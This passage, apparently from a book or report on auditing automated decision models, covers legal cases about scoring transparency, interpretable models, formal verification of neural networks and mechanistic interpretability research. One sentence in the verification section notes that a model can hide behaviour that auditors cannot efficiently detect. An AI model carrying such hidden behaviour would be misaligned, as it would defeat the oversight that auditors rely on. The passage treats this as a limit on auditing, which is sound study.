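A teacher with an index below −2 fell into the lowest of five categories. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers vs. Houston Independent School District* (2017) a federal court in Texas considered whether teachers had any fair way to contest their scores.

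The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The union's expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far greater access to the underlying code than any teacher would. SAS kept its source code and other details of the method secret, so the case did not test full disclosure. But the judge also identified a problem that the code alone would not solve. The district had told teachers that correcting one person's score would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's report. A teacher who wanted to verify one score would therefore need the data behind all of them.

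The judge refused to dismiss the claim that this denied teachers a fair procedure. He dismissed the others, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. He used "accuracy" to mean that SAS calculated the score correctly by its own method from the right data. He treated whether the score measures effective teaching as a separate question, and on that he held only that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that they cannot independently test or challenge, according to the American Federation of Teachers' announcement, *Federal Suit Settlement*.

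### Why a formula is not an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The score it sent her suggested very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

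A court in Vienna asked an expert what an agency would have to disclose to a woman it had scored. The expert said she should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the agency should also give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information.

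In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), by contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Merely handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail does not meet this duty, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

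In the seven-rule loan network, for example, an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 scores 30. The lender could explain this by telling her that she would have scored 40 with a debt of 5 and 20 with a debt of 15. She can use this information without seeing any of the 13 parameters.

She also has to take the lender's word for it. This worried the Vienna court because the agency's first account had apparently been false, and the court thought that only the expert's longer list would allow anyone to verify the information. The Court of Justice did not require the agency to give that list to the customer. An agency that invokes trade secrets must show the protected material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The judgment therefore concerns what a company owes a customer, not what an expert can learn from a formula. A short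 explanation that someone else can check is more useful to the customer than a complete one that she cannot follow.

### Should high-stakes models be readable from the start?

The people in these cases all had to work with systems that others had already built. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that designers should build readable models in the first place. Her first argument is about surrogates and other after-the-fact explanations. If an explanation matched the model in every case, people could use it instead of the model. Otherwise, the explanation is sometimes wrong, and its readers can't tell when.

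The second argument is that opaque models are often no more accurate than readable ones, at least when the data consist of meaningful columns such as age or number of late payments. In Rudin's best-known example, a short list of rules predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. A reader can quickly see that the rules treat a 19-year-old man differently from a 19-year-old woman, and debate whether that is acceptable.

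Reading can also expose problems that tests of accuracy miss. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Asthma patients in the data died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have lost the treatment that protected them. A test on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but a doctor who reads a negative weight next to "asthma" can object immediately.

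The evidence on accuracy mostly supports Rudin for tabular data. Vidal and colleagues built pruned single trees that were almost as accurate as the ensembles they replaced, though ensembles of ten shallow trees are not hard to match. In the apartment experiments, the two-input model was nearly as accurate as the eight-input one, but the researchers had deliberately kept the two similar. Industry practice is perhaps better evidence. According to Lipton, the credit-scoring company FICO has trained credit models with logistic regression, a close relative of the linear model, and gave interpretability as a reason.

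Lipton's point about size applies even when designers choose a readable type of model. A linear model with 5,000 inputs is still too long to work through, and cutting it to ten inputs may make it less accurate. The loss of accuracy varies between data sets, so a lender has to train both models and compare them. If the shorter model is a little worse, someone must decide how many more wrong decisions to accept in exchange for readability. A readable model can also be a bad one, as Amsterdam found when it built one to detect welfare fraud.

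Operators also object that people who can read a model can game it. Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, replies that this is a danger only if people can change the relevant facts easily and without really improving their standing. A borrower who builds up a better payment history to raise a credit score has become a better risk. But borrowers can improve some other parts of the score without becoming better risks. Lipton's example is the debt ratio, which they can improve just by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same. A designer could leave out inputs that are so easy to manipulate, and a readable model at least makes them easy to spot.

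Rudin's case is weakest for images, sound and language. Unlike an applicant's income, a single pixel or word fragment means almost nothing by itself, so a readable weight on it would explain little. The accurate models for these tasks are large neural networks, and no model that a person could read through comes close to the abilities of a trillion-parameter language model.

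## Can a computer prove that the model behaves correctly?

A computer can prove that a network obeys an exact rule for every input in a chosen range, even if nobody understands how the network works. Programs called verifiers now do this within seconds for many small networks. For large networks, they mostly prove statements about slight variations on a single input. Verifiers can only check rules that somebody has managed to write as inequalities.

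### Searching for a counterexample

Take the loan network with seven rules again, and suppose the lender approves applicants who score above 35. The lender assures an auditor that it never approves anyone who earns at most 60 and owes between 20 and 40. The auditor could score thousands of such applicants without finding an exception, and there might still be one. To rule that out, a verifier has to answer this question:

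Is there an applicant with 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 60 and 20 ≤ x₂ ≤ 40 whose score is above 35?

This question is a case of the reachability problem. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) defines the problem for a network N and two lists of linear inequalities, one about the inputs and one about the outputs. The task is to decide whether some input x satisfies the input list while N(x) satisfies the output list. An auditor uses the input list to specify the cases of interest and the output list to specify the outputs that must not occur.

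If such an input exists, it is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the model once. If none exists, the lender's claim is true of every applicant in the range, including those nobody has tested. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) calls a verifier sound if its answers are always correct and complete if it always finishes.

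### Four billion easy problems

The question is easy once someone has fixed which hidden units are on. If all three units of the loan network are on, the score is 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 30, and the verifier needs a point that satisfies

2x₁ − 3x₂ − 30 > 35

together with the limits on income and debt and the three conditions that keep the units on (x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 10, x₂ ≥ 15 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 70). Everything here is a linear inequality, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently even with a great many variables. This one has no solution. The verifier can then try the other seven on-off patterns, and if none of them has a solution either, the lender's claim is proved.

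Each extra hidden unit doubles the number of patterns. The 385-parameter network has 32 hidden units, so it has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, patterns. Checking them all at a thousand linear programs a second would take about 50 days. Most of these patterns are impossible with only ten inputs. But a network with 100 hidden units and at least as many inputs can produce all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, and checking those at the same speed would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years.

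### Why nobody expects a fast general method

A cleverer method might skip nearly all the patterns, but probably no method is fast for every network, because reachability is NP-complete. Guy Katz and colleagues gave the original proof in 2017. Sälzer and Lange found gaps in it, repaired them, and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

Their proof translates a well-known hard problem, 3SAT, into a question about a network. A 3SAT problem is a logical formula such as

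(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C).

The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for A, B and C makes every bracket true. The corresponding network has one input for each variable, a, b and c, each between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For each variable, two hidden units together compute

max(0, ½ − a) + max(0, a − ½).

This comes to ½ if a is exactly 0 or 1, and to less if a is anything in between. For each bracket, one more unit computes a penalty. The penalty for the first bracket is

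max(0, 1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if all three variables are false and 0 if at least one is true. The second bracket contains "not A" and "not C", so its penalty uses 1 − a and 1 − c in place of a and c.

The network's output is the sum of the variable terms minus the penalties. With three variables, the output can reach 1.5 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every penalty is zero, which means the inputs are a solution to the formula. So deciding whether the network can output 1.5 is the same as deciding whether the formula has a solution. A formula with n variables and m brackets needs only 2n + m hidden units. A fast method for every reachability problem would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, and through 3SAT every other problem in the class NP, which includes thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and design for which researchers have found no fast method in decades.

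Reachability is also in NP, so a "yes" answer has a short certificate. Sälzer and Lange use the on-off pattern as the certificate, because anyone can check a given pattern with one linear program. Auditors need a "no" answer to clear the model, but nobody knows of a short certificate that works for every "no" answer.

The problem stays NP-hard even for simpler networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks whose parameters take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove it for networks only four units wide. They also consider systems that feed a network's output back in as its next input. If the number of rounds has no limit, no algorithm can answer every reachability question about such systems, however long it runs. For networks that use the smooth functions sigmoid or tanh instead of ReLU,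 Isac and colleagues show that the question of whether any exact algorithm exists is equivalent to one in logic that has been open since the 1950s.

### What hardness does not imply

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It means that any method will probably be slow on some networks, but not necessarily on the one being audited. Most theorists believe that NP-complete problems have no fast solutions, but nobody has proved it. This is the P versus NP problem.

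*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes an annual contest for verifiers. One set of 100 networks encodes random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and half of the formulas are solvable. The networks are built with the same kind of construction as the hardness proof. Four verifiers gave the right answer for all 100, with a time limit of about 100 seconds each.

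However, random formulas are not the hardest, and an operator who wanted to hide something would not choose a network at random. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient method can find, even with full access to the weights.

### Proving the lender's claim by hand

The best verifiers combine two techniques, bound propagation and branch-and-bound. Both can be done by hand on the loan network, whose score is 20 + h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃.

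Bound propagation calculates how large or small each unit can get. For incomes from 0 to 60 and debts from 20 to 40, the first unit, max(0, x₁ − 2x₂ − 10), is largest when income is 60 and debt is 20, which gives 10. The second, max(0, x₂ − 15), is at least 5. The third, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 70), is at most 30. The score therefore cannot exceed 20 + 10 − 10 + 30 = 50.

This bound is correct but too weak to prove that nobody scores above 35. It combines the best case for the first unit, a debt of 20, with the best case for the third, a debt of 40, and no applicant has both. Branch-and-bound deals with this by splitting the range and calculating new bounds for each part:

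| Debt | h₁ at most | h₂ at least | h₃ at most | Score at most | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 to 40 | 10 | 5 | 30 | 50 | undecided, so split |
| 30 to 40 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 20 | proved |
| 20 to 30 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 40 | undecided, so split |
| 25 to 30 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | proved |
| 20 to 25 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 35 | proved |

The three proved rows cover every debt from 20 to 40, so the lender's claim is true. If the lender had claimed that these applicants never score above 29, the applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 20 would be a counterexample, with a score of 30. Verifiers usually search for a counterexample first, because finding one makes it unnecessary to attempt a proof. They do this by changing the inputs slightly in whichever direction moves the output closer to violating the claim.

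Real verifiers use sharper bounds. The CROWN family of methods keeps each bound as a linear expression in the inputs, which accounts for two units depending on the same debt. On the loan network, this lowers the first bound from 50 to 42.5 before any splitting. Many verifiers can also split on whether a unit is on or off, which helps when a network has thousands of inputs and halving their ranges one by one would take too long. In the worst case, splitting still produces exponentially many pieces. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that verification is NP-hard in general but that verifiers have improved rapidly.

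### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The 2026 competition ran 13 verifiers on 3,373 queries in its main track, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The networks and properties differ so much, though, that the total means little on its own. These are some of the results that Ladner and colleagues report:

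| Networks | Parameters | What each query covers | Most queries solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within fixed limits | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around variants of one sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | A range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to one image | 200 of 200 |
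| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to one image | 36 of 45 |
| VGG16, image recognition | 138 million | Changes to between one and all of an image's pixels | 18 of 18 |

ACAS Xu is the field's oldest test and the best evidence of progress. Its 45 networks use five inputs to compute which way an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 hidden units that can be on or off, which gives about 2 × 10^90 possible patterns. When researchers first ran the test's queries about the networks' behavior, some took days and others never finished. Three verifiers have now solved all 186 queries, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. α,β-CROWN often took only about two seconds per proof.

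An auditor would also want properties like those of ACAS Xu, which define what the network must advise across a range of situations. Proofs about the controllers are even closer to what an auditor needs, because they cover every state the system can be in within set limits. These networks have only two to six inputs, but verifiers have also had some success with networks that have hundreds. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties of a set of networks for databases and video streaming, which have up to 308 inputs, almost as many as Rotterdam's model. These properties limit the network's error over a range of inputs or require a larger output for a larger input. Seven verifiers also settled all 62 queries about networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from 400 to 800 inputs. Some of those queries test whether the estimate stays within an expected range when the inputs are within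 given limits. The result applies only within those limits, and wider limits are usually harder to check.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. Each property concerns a single photograph, and some let only one pixel vary, so most values inside the network hardly change. On the traffic sign networks, which are about a hundred times smaller, the verifiers found 36 counterexamples and proved no properties.

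A developer can make proofs easier by training the network with verification in mind, but this reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way. One classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0 per cent that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 of its range would not lead to a wrong answer. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. An auditor who receives a finished model cannot retrain it to make proofs easier.

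Language models are much larger than any network in the competition. Ling-2.6-1T has a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks with more than a few million neurons as still challenging for verifiers.

### Can the auditor trust the verifier?

Verifiers are programs too, so they can have bugs. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the competition, received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and nnenum received 58. Even α,β-CROWN received one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 queries and received no penalties, although its developers had an AI coding agent write it in two months.

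The organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they require no evidence for a claim that a property holds. They count such a claim as correct unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample. The perfect score on the vision transformers is therefore hard to interpret. The verifier ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN, in second place, could prove only 123. The researchers who set the queries had removed images for which a standard attack finds a counterexample, and no verifier found one in the competition. A program that always answered "holds" would therefore also have scored 200. ACT may well be right, but it received ten penalties on other sets of queries. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate, simpler program can check, and auditors should also want such proofs.

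Rounding causes a subtler problem. Most verifiers model a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but computers keep only a limited number of digits. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network performs thousands or millions of such additions, in an order that depends on the software and the chip. If a score is extremely close to the threshold, the same network can therefore give different decisions on different machines.

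Earlier competitions tolerated small violations of the constraints in a counterexample, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers. In 2026 they ran every claimed counterexample in one fixed version of the software and required its input to satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output missed its constraint by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still got its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise other verifiers. Ladner and colleagues admit that this makes borderline cases reproducible but does not settle which answer is right. ONNX, the standard file format for the networks, does not help because, according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), it has no formal definition of what its operations compute.

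Rounding differences matter little for most audits, since an applicant who misses the threshold by a ten-thousandth of a point is a borderline case either way. An auditor can also add a safety margin by proving that no score in the range exceeds 34.9 instead of 35. Without such a margin, a proof about real numbers may not hold for the program that makes the decisions, because the program rounds.

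### Small neighbourhoods of chosen inputs

Most of the properties in the competition are forms of local robustness. The auditor picks one input c and a small distance ε, and the verifier tries to prove that the network assigns the same class to every x with

|xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i.

For the vision transformers, ε is 1/255, or one step of brightness in each colour of each pixel. Such a proof is useful against an attacker who alters images imperceptibly. It doesn't cover the next photograph or show that the network's original answer was right. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which presents a tool for writing and checking specifications, notes that research on verifying machine-learned models has focused on this one family of properties.

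Proving that a model is robust around many inputs does not prove that it is robust everywhere. Suppose a lender's model has ten inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a verifier proves for each of 10,000 past applicants that the decision stays the same if every input changes by at most 0.05. Each proof covers a box with sides of at most 0.1, which contains at most 0.1¹⁰ of the possible inputs. All 10,000 boxes together cover at most a millionth of the possible inputs, so the next applicant can easily fall outside them.

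Some rules that matter to lenders do cover all inputs at once. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) gives the example of monotonicity, which credit-scoring regulations require. It means that a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. A verifier can check this by pairing two copies of the network, giving them applicants who are identical except that one has a higher value for the risk factor, and searching for a case in which that applicant gets the lower score. The paper proves that this is no harder in principle than checking robustness. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu-type networks, and four verifiers found a counterexample to every one.

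### Explaining one decision can be as hard as verifying it

An auditor who cannot prove anything about a model as a whole faces the same difficulty in explaining individual decisions exactly, because an exact explanation must also hold for inputs the model has not seen. The proof about the loan network, for instance, is also an explanation, because it shows that a debt of 20 guarantees refusal for every applicant who earns at most 60.

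Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied how hard it is to compute explanations for ensembles, whose members vote on each decision. They considered five tasks. For ensembles of linear models, the tasks become intractable in the worst case with very few members:

| Task | Question | Linear models needed to make it hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check a sufficient reason | Do these inputs guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? | 2 |
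| Minimum change required | How few inputs would have to change to reverse the decision? | 2 |
| Minimum sufficient reason | What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision? | 5 |
| Count completions | If these inputs stay fixed, what share of the possible values for the others leaves the decision unchanged? | 1 |
| SHAP | How much does an input contribute on average, over all combinations of the other inputs? | 1 |

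With one linear model, the first three tasks are easy. For example, an auditor can find the fewest changes that would reverse a decision by ranking the inputs by how far each could move the score, then changing them in that order. With two models, this method can fail because a change that moves one model toward the opposite decision can move the other away from it. Bassan and colleagues prove that the two-model case is hard by starting from the subset-sum problem, a hard problem that asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to exactly a target T. One linear model can test whether a sum is at least T and another whether it is at most T, so both output yes only if the sum is exactly T. Deciding whether any input makes two linear models both output yes can therefore be as hard as solving subset-sum.

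The subset-sum problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits. Two scorecards with weights like 5 and 12 would be easy to explain exactly, so the theorem describes ensembles in general and does not rule out explaining a particular pair. Bassan and colleagues show that counting completions and computing SHAP values can also be done efficiently for a single linear model if its weights are small whole numbers.

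For an ensemble with a fixed number of decision trees, a computer can do every task except finding the minimum sufficient reason in time that grows polynomially with the size of the trees. That time grows roughly as mᵏ, where m is the number of leaves in each tree and k is the number of trees, so the tasks are manageable for three trees but not for Rotterdam's 500. Making the trees smaller doesn't solve the problem, because the tasks are still intractable in general for ensembles of many tiny trees. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

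These results apply to exact explanations. Popular SHAP software often estimates the values from a sample, which is much faster but doesn't guarantee exact values. A particular ensemble, like a particular network, may also turn out to be easy to analyze.

### Nobody has written "creditworthy" as an inequality

Every proof in this section starts from a specification, but the rules that people most want to check are seldom written as one. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a program that classifies photographs of animals. The program is correct if it recognises dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but verifying this would require a mathematical definition of when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who had that definition would probably not need the network.

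Researchers tried to bridge this gap for the sentence classifiers in the competition. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks, so one of the classifiers recognises questions like "are you a robot?". Ideally, the specification would cover every way of asking, but nobody can list them all. The researchers instead took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, converted each into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It succeeded for only 418 of 1,080 boxes across two such classifiers.

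Neither outcome necessarily shows whether the model meets the original requirement. A person can ask the question in words that fall outside the box, so a proof does not guarantee that the classifier will recognise it. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. A verifier checking a welfare model could likewise report a violation for a pregnant man, unless the auditor specifies which inputs are possible as well as which outputs are acceptable. With 315 variables, that is a lot of work.

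Verifiers can check some mathematical definitions of "not discriminatory". *NNV3* (2026), which presents the latest version of a verification tool, tested two of them on networks trained on US census records. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing only a person's sensitive attribute, such as their sex, does not change the outcome. The tool proved this for 87 to 89 per cent of the people tested, in less than a second each. Individual fairness requires the outcome to stay the same even when the person's other characteristics also vary slightly. The tool could prove this for a smaller share of people as the permitted variation grew.

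Proving counterfactual fairness for one person adds little if the attribute has two values, because an auditor can check the same thing by running the model twice, once with each value, as Lighthouse Reports did for gender in Rotterdam. A proof is more useful when the other inputs can vary too, or when the claim covers everyone. Even a proof for every possible applicant would not rule out discrimination through inputs correlated with the attribute.

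Statistical parity requires a model to flag two groups equally often. It does not fit the reachability format because no single person can be a counterexample to it. Whether parity holds depends on who applies, so the specification would have to describe the population, and a model could satisfy parity one year and violate it the next with the same parameters. *NNV3* does not yet handle such group-level definitions.

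A verifier can prove that a lender's model never approves anyone with debt above a certain level, or that extra income never counts against an applicant, because these properties concern only the model's inputs and outputs, and the parameters contain everything needed to check them. But it can't prove that the people the model approves are creditworthy, because whether they will repay their loans is a fact about them that can't be computed from the parameters.

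## Can researchers work out how the model reaches its answers?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the steps by which a network computes its outputs from its parameters and internal activity. They have worked out these steps for some small networks, and in large networks they can often find the parts responsible for a particular behaviour. Nobody has fully explained a large network, and a serious attempt to explain a network with only 432 parameters has so far failed.

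### Why one parameter means nothing by itself

The first hidden unit of the seven-rule loan network is max(0, x₁ − 2x₂ − 10), and the score adds its output. If the lender multiplies all three numbers in the unit by ten, giving max(0, 10x₁ − 20x₂ − 100), and adds only a tenth of the output to the score, every applicant still gets the same score. The weight on income in this unit could be 1, 10 or any other positive number, so an auditor can't interpret its size without knowing the weight on the unit's output. The auditor also needs the output weight to interpret a weight's sign. The second unit, max(0, x₂ − 15), has a positive weight on debt, but debt lowers the score through this unit because the score subtracts twice the unit's output.

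In an informal note, the researcher Chris Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, the machine instructions a computer produces from readable source code. He compares the architecture to the processor that runs the program, and a hidden unit, or neuron, to a variable or memory location. Engineers can work backwards from compiled programs by guessing what each variable holds and checking the guess.

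Interpretability researchers test an explanation by switching off part of the network (an "ablation"), or replacing its output with what the explanation predicts, and running the network again. If the explanation is right, removing a part it identifies as irrelevant should change almost nothing, while removing an essential part should ruin the answers.

### A network that adds by going round in circles

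The best-known success is a network that adds numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts at zero after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small network of the type used in chatbots, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It has 512 neurons and about 226,000 parameters in total. For a long time it only memorised the training pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through them it began to get nearly all the other pairs right.

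Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network first converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). It then combines them using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, it scores every possible answer c from 0 to 112 by

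cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The network does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the five results and picks the answer with the highest total. Only the correct answer makes all five cosines equal to 1. For 100 + 50 and c = 37, a + b − c is 113, so each angle is a whole number of turns and each cosine is 1. If the five count equally, the total is 5. For c = 38, the cosines are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2.

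Several findings support the claim that the network adds using trigonometry. The weights that convert the numbers contain waves at only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network use five of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with one frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variation in the neuron's output. When Nanda and colleagues replaced all 433 with their formulas, the network's loss (a measure of how far off its predictions are) rose by only 3 per cent and its accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions significantly worse. Removing everything except those five frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output had been making the predictions slightly worse.

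Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that even this explanation by Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues explained that step for a related type of network. Its neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. The explanation also held for 150 further networks.

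An auditor could check this network without this work by running it on all 12,769 pairs, but the explanation shows why its answers are right. The researchers knew what the network was supposed to compute and could recognise trigonometric identities in its weights, whereas nobody has an equivalent formula for creditworthiness.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A good explanation of a model should make the model easier to verify. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check one by one. The transformers averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy.

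Their mechanism is simple. An attention step decides how much weight to give each of the four numbers, and the weight grows about 3.4-fold each time a number increases by one. The largest number therefore gets most of the weight, and the network copies it to the output. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to write 102 kinds of proof. Each calculates, from the parameters, an accuracy that the network is certain to reach:

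| What the proof relies on | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running every sequence | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Splitting the network into three paths, which leaves far fewer cases to check | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also grouping small numbers together, because they get little attention | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also replacing the attention scores and a minor path with simpler approximations | 28.3% | 2 million |

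The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower, which is a very good trade for a model too big to check exhaustively. The proofs that need even less arithmetic guarantee much lower accuracy, although the networks themselves are just as accurate. The last proof needs about as much arithmetic as the third because Gross and colleagues could not find a way to check the copying step with much less.

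The guarantees fall because a proof must allow for the worst possible values in any part of the network that remains unexplained. If ten components can each push a score up or down by 1, random pushes typically add up to about 3, but a proof must allow for 10 unless it accounts for how they combine. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores, the individual errors were small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

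The researchers suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. This would be a serious problem for deep networks, where errors can pass through dozens of layers. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantees were stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, including ones that researchers found by other methods. An auditor could use the proofs this way even when the guarantee is too weak to rely on.

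### Where 432 parameters are too many

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks, to show how far the field still has to go. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC does not fully understand the next one it studied closely, which has 432.

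ARC sets a high standard for explaining a network, requiring an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from the parameters, without running it on examples. For a network with ten parameters that compares two numbers, x₀ and x₁, ARC showed that the difference between the two output scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four of the regions, the network always gives the right answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only when the two numbers are almost the same. The resulting estimate of the error rate is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

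Checking region by region no longer works for the 432-parameter network, which reads ten numbers in turn and updates 16 neurons after each. ARC found that one neuron holds roughly the largest number before the latest, and another holds how far the latest number exceeded it. Three others use these two values to compute the largest number with one position left out. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have too many connections for ARC to describe this way. ARC also built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained one. So the researchers know a good way to do the task, but they can't show that the trained network does it that way.

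An auditor who only wants to know the 432-parameter network's accuracy can test it on 10,000 random lists and get within about half a percentage point. ARC's practical target is to produce estimates at least as accurate as such a test with the same amount of computation, and it would consider doing so for this network a major breakthrough. Methods that meet this target could be most useful for failures too rare to show up in a sample. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still presented these networks as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

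Developers could instead train networks that are easier to explain. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. They then removed the parts of the network that a given task did not need. One of the remaining circuits closes quotations in computer code. Its early neurons detect whether the opening mark is single or double, and a later attention step copies that information to the end of the quotation.

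Making the weights sparser made the networks less capable for their size, and the researchers struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They suggest the method might also help explain existing networks, but their results on this are preliminary, so for now it mostly helps people who are still designing a model.

### Do neurons have one job each?

Explaining a large network would be easier if each neuron stood for something people recognise, but for several years most researchers thought that neurons generally did not. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Polysemanticity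 and superposition are easy to confuse, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and instead trained a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder, to re-express a network's internal activity as a longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. An auditor who reads these features relies on an approximation of the network.

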